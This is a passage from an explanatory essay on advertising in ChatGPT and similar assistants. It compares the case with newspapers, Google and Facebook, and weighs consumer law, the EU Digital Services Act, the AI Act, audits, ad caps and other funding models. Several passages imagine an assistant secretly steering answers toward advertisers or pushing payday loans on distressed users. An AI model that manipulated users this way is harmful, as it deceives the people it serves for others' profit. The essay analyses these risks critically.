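*Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021), by Beattie, Durante and colleagues, examined how American newspapers covered car recalls, where safety was at stake. The newspapers wrote less about recalls by manufacturers that had advertised more with them over the previous two years. The gap was larger for more serious defects, which readers presumably most wanted to know about. Competition with other newspapers for readers reduced the bias, while competition with websites for advertisers increased it.

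These results suggest that independence can last, but that it depends on how much a publication needs particular advertisers. The two newspapers relied much less on fund companies than the magazines did. ChatGPT has some protection because it has more than 100,000 advertisers, and OpenAI could lose almost any one of them without much harm. But that doesn't protect against changes that help advertisers in general, such as answers that encourage people to buy.

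A newspaper's staff can also enforce its promise to keep advertising separate from journalism. In 1999 the Los Angeles Times published a magazine issue about the Staples Center, a new sports arena, and secretly agreed to share the profits with the arena. More than 300 journalists signed a protest, and the publisher apologised. The journalists could recognise the problem because the deal involved a specific magazine issue. But an engineer at an AI company might never learn that a small change in a training target came from the advertising department.

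### Google's labels and the 2019 dispute

Google has always labelled its search ads, but it has changed the labels over time. In June 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, warned search companies that the difference between ads and ordinary results had become less noticeable. It cited a survey in which nearly half of searchers didn't recognise the ads at the top as separate from the results. Later that year Google replaced the coloured background behind its ads with a small yellow label on each one. In 2016 it made the label green, the same colour as the web addresses in the results, and later changed it to black.

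Google has also taken steps to set ads apart more clearly. It adopted the plainer word "Sponsored" in 2022, and in 2025 it began grouping text ads under one heading and letting people hide them. So a requirement for clear labels leaves a company a lot of freedom in design, and the company can measure how each design affects clicks.

Internal emails from the US antitrust case against Google show that advertising targets put pressure on the team running its search engine. In early 2019 Google's search revenue was at risk of missing its target, and executives declared an emergency over weak growth in the number of searches. Ben Gomes, who ran search, objected that his team was "getting too close to the money". He warned that Google could easily increase searches in ways that hurt users, for example by turning off spelling correction so that people had to search again.

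The emails don't show that Google made its results worse to get more searches, and Google says its ad systems don't affect ordinary results. Gomes's objection suggests that the separation worked for a time. But it depended partly on a senior person being responsible for search and not for ads. In 2020 Google put Prabhakar Raghavan, who was already in charge of advertising, in charge of search as well, and Gomes moved to education products.

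As far as anyone has shown, Google has kept its most important promise, that nobody can buy a higher place in its ordinary results. But that promise didn't cover favouring its own services, and in 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for giving its shopping service better placement than rivals. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. OpenAI's principle has a similar weakness, because a commission on a purchase isn't an ad. OpenAI's announcement also says that ChatGPT's answers reflect what is most helpful to the user. That would cover commissions but is harder to test.

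### Facebook's votes and the price of lost trust

In 2009 Facebook promised that users' votes on changes to its policies would be binding if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 669,000 people voted, far fewer than the roughly 300 million required, and 88% of them opposed the proposed changes. Facebook went ahead with the changes, which included abolishing the votes. This didn't break the promise, which was almost worthless because the threshold was so high.

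The FTC's settlement with Facebook, which became final in 2012, was a stronger constraint because it made misleading users about privacy a breach of a legal order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order, about 9% of its revenue the year before. Among other things, the FTC said Facebook had used phone numbers for advertising after people had given them to secure their accounts.

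Suppose a company earned $500 million a year by secretly steering answers, and regulators took seven years to act, as they did after Facebook's 2012 order. The company would have earned $3.5 billion by then, so a $5 billion penalty would make steering unprofitable on average only if the chance of being caught were above 70%.

Losing customers could cost OpenAI more than a fine would. Ads made up about 4% of its annualised revenue just before the 2026 holiday season, so losing a little over 4% of its other revenue in a scandal would cost it as much as ads brought in. This gives OpenAI a strong reason to keep its promises now. That incentive will weaken if ad revenue grows towards the $100 billion planned for 2030, and it doesn't discourage changes that nobody notices.

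### Consumer protection law

OpenAI wrote its principles voluntarily, but American law gives them some force. The FTC can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. OpenAI would probably break this rule if it let advertisers influence answers while promising not to. Even a company that had promised nothing could break it by presenting a paid recommendation as neutral advice, since the FTC's policy on native advertising treats an ad as deceptive if people can't tell it's an ad.

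The law allows OpenAI to change its promises openly, and the main limit is on how it treats data collected under the old ones. In a 2004 case, the FTC objected when Gateway Learning rented out customer information it had collected under a promise not to share it. On that reasoning, OpenAI could announce a weaker privacy policy for future conversations but would have trouble applying it to past ones.

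The FTC also has to discover the deception. A first offence usually leads to an order about future conduct, because in 2021 the Supreme Court limited the agency's power to recover money. If the order only requires disclosure, it may change little, as the book experiment showed.

EU consumer law bans search results that don't clearly disclose payment for a higher ranking. A broader rule against hiding commercial intent would probably cover a chatbot's written answer even if it doesn't count as a list of search results. National authorities enforce these rules, and for violations that affect people in several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's revenue in those countries. American and European disclosure rules don't stop a company from tuning its assistant to bring users back more often.

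### The Digital Services Act and the AI Act

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation*, ChatGPT had 159.1 million such users when the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The duties begin in January 2027 and will require OpenAI to publish a searchable record of its ads, including who paid for each ad, when it ran, how the advertiser targeted it and how many people it reached.

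The record will show researchers when a company started advertising, which they need to know to compare ChatGPT's recommendations before and after. But it won't include ChatGPT's answers, so they would have to collect those themselves.

The Act also requires the largest services to assess and reduce the risks they create for things like elections, health and children, and to pay for an independent audit every year. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2.1 billion on OpenAI's projected 2026 revenue of $35 billion. The audits cover a company's duties under the Act, which don't include keeping answers independent of advertisers. Auditors would examine that only if they treated advertisers' influence as part of a wider risk.

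Constantin points out a gap in the Act. It bans ads targeted with sensitive personal data, such as health or religion, but only on "online platforms", and the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine. The Commission apparently chose that category to avoid giving OpenAI legal protection for what ChatGPT writes. The EU's general privacy law partly fills the gap by restricting the use of sensitive data, usually by requiring explicit consent. The gap matters because OpenAI has to detect emotional distress to keep ads away from it, and the same system could be used to find distressed people.

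The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025, and violations can bring fines of up to 7% of worldwide revenue. To enforce it, a regulator has to show that the technique seriously weakened someone's ability to make an informed decision, changed what they did, and caused or was likely to cause significant harm. Under the Act's introductory text, ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

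The chatbot that persuaded people to take a sponsored book would probably fall outside the ban, because a less suitable book does little harm. The case for applying the ban would be much stronger if an assistant pushed payday loans on people in financial distress. The Act also separately bans exploiting people's economic vulnerability to distort their behaviour in harmful ways. Neither ban would cover a small bias in shopping advice, even if it cost a billion users a few dollars each.

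### Proposals in Congress

In January 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies to ask about advertising in chatbots. Such a letter can put a company's answers on record, and a false answer could embarrass the company later. But a single senator can't force a company to reply or hand over documents.

Markey has also proposed a Youth AI Privacy Act. OpenAI already says it shows no ads to users it knows or predicts to be under 18. If Congress passes the bill, it could make that a legal duty, though OpenAI would still have to identify children correctly. A law limited to young people would not cover the adults who see ChatGPT's ads.

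### Audits and internal separation

*OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls for regular independent audits of AI advertising, strict separation between the staff who optimise ads and the staff who align the model, and a ban on paid influence over answers. It suggests building partly on SB-942, a California law that requires companies to disclose AI-generated content. That law would be little help because it covers images, video and audio, and ChatGPT users already know that a machine wrote the reply.

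An auditor with access to a company's systems could test whether an assistant's answers are independent of advertising much more directly than an outsider could. The auditor could read the instructions given to the model, check whether its training data included clicks or purchases, and see which measures the company used to decide whether to release an update. They could also ask the model the same thousands of shopping questions with and without the advertising system running. That comparison would miss bias already trained into the model, so the auditor would still need the training records.

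OpenAI has begun to allow this kind of access for other purposes. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes outside groups working on site at OpenAI to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, and OpenAI could extend it to advertising. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* mentions pilots with the measurement firms DoubleVerify and IAS, but these serve advertisers by checking whether conversations suit their brands.

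Audits can fail, as they did at Facebook. The FTC's order required regular outside assessments of Facebook's privacy programme. The accounting firm PwC concluded that the programme was working effectively in a period when Facebook already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained users' data. An auditor may check whether a company follows its own procedures without checking whether those procedures protect anyone. The company being audited also usually pays the auditor, and an annual audit can miss a model that the company has already replaced.

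Internal separation applies all year round, but it has to cover more than software. The separate advertising code and models that EconoTimes describes keep ads out of an answer while ChatGPT is writing it. To keep advertising out of the model's design, OpenAI would also have to exclude ad clicks and purchases from training, hide ad revenue from the people who choose between versions of the model, and ensure that those people's bonuses don't depend on ad sales.

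Suppose a test compares two versions of ChatGPT, and version A solves 1% more of users' problems while version B earns 3% more from ads. Staff who can't see ad revenue will choose A. But if the chief executive later asks them why revenue is below target, they may start to prefer versions that increase the number of shopping questions, which they can still see. Separation works best when the person in charge of the assistant has no revenue target, and few companies would organise their main product that way.

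### A limit on ads

A regulator could also cap the number of ads, as governments have long done for television. American law limits commercials in children's programmes to 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays. For an assistant, the equivalent might be at most one ad for every six messages. Economic theory suggests that a moderate cap can help users when ads do a lot of harm, but that too tight a cap can leave poorer users without a free service.

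A cap on ads could also remove the company's motive to prolong conversations. In the earlier illustration, each answer cost 0.4 cents and the company earned 1.8 cents from an ad every three messages, so it gained 0.2 cents from each extra message. With one ad every six messages, it would lose 0.1 cents on each extra message. The motive would return if the company could earn more than 2.4 cents per ad.

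The company would therefore want to make each ad more effective, which it could do through closer targeting or larger formats. Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More* that OpenAI introduced a wider standard ad in October 2026 and opened multi-image ads to all advertisers. A rule would also have to specify whether a ten-minute conversation with a Sponsored Agent counts as one ad. A cap would not limit steering, which needs no visible ad.

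### Paying for assistants in other ways

When Hitzig left OpenAI, she proposed three alternatives, which The Decoder summarises in *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. In the first, businesses that profit from AI would pay a surcharge to fund access for everyone else. She compares this to the American system in which phone companies pay into a fund for affordable rural service.

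At present, a manageable surcharge of a little over 4% on OpenAI's other revenue would replace the $2 billion a year it was earning from ads before the holidays. If only businesses paid it, and they supplied half of that other revenue, the rate would be about 8%. Customers could avoid the charge by moving to a rival or running an open-weight model, so a law would probably have to apply it to every provider. The rate could also rise, as the phone fund's did, from about 6% of the relevant revenue in 2000 to more than a third in 2025, partly because that revenue had shrunk.

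Hitzig's second proposal accepts advertising but gives an independent body binding power over how the company uses people's data. Meta's Oversight Board, one of her examples, can overrule the company on individual posts, but its advice on wider policy isn't binding. In 2025 the board criticised Meta for announcing major changes to its content rules hastily. A board for ChatGPT would need binding power over policy, access to internal records and funding that OpenAI couldn't withdraw.

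Her third idea is a data cooperative. In Switzerland, members of a cooperative called MIDATA store their health data in a shared system and decide which research projects may use it. ChatGPT's users could give a cooperative control over whether advertisers benefit from their conversations. It could bargain for millions of people, whereas an individual can only accept the settings on offer. But OpenAI would have to agree to deal with the cooperative, unless the law required it to, and most people may not want to keep up with another organisation's votes.

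Governments could also pay for an assistant directly. At 0.4 cents an answer, answering 300 messages a month would cost $14.40 a year per person, or $144 million for ten million people. This illustrative figure leaves out staff, security and any work on the model. Swiss public institutions have built and released an open model called Apertus, which shows that public bodies can do some of this work. Public funding would remove the advertisers but could give politicians a way to influence answers, so the service would need legal independence like that of good public broadcasters.

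Companies can also promise not to sell ads. Anthropic's pledge covers more than OpenAI's principles. It rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertiser influence on answers, and product placements the user didn't ask for, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). While the pledge stands, secretly breaking it would probably count as deception under American law.

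Anthropic has reserved the right to change its mind, but it could make the pledge harder to abandon by writing it into subscribers' contracts for a fixed period, with refunds if it introduced ads before the period ended. Free users have no payments to refund, so their contracts would need a different penalty, such as Anthropic paying a charity for every month in which it showed them ads.
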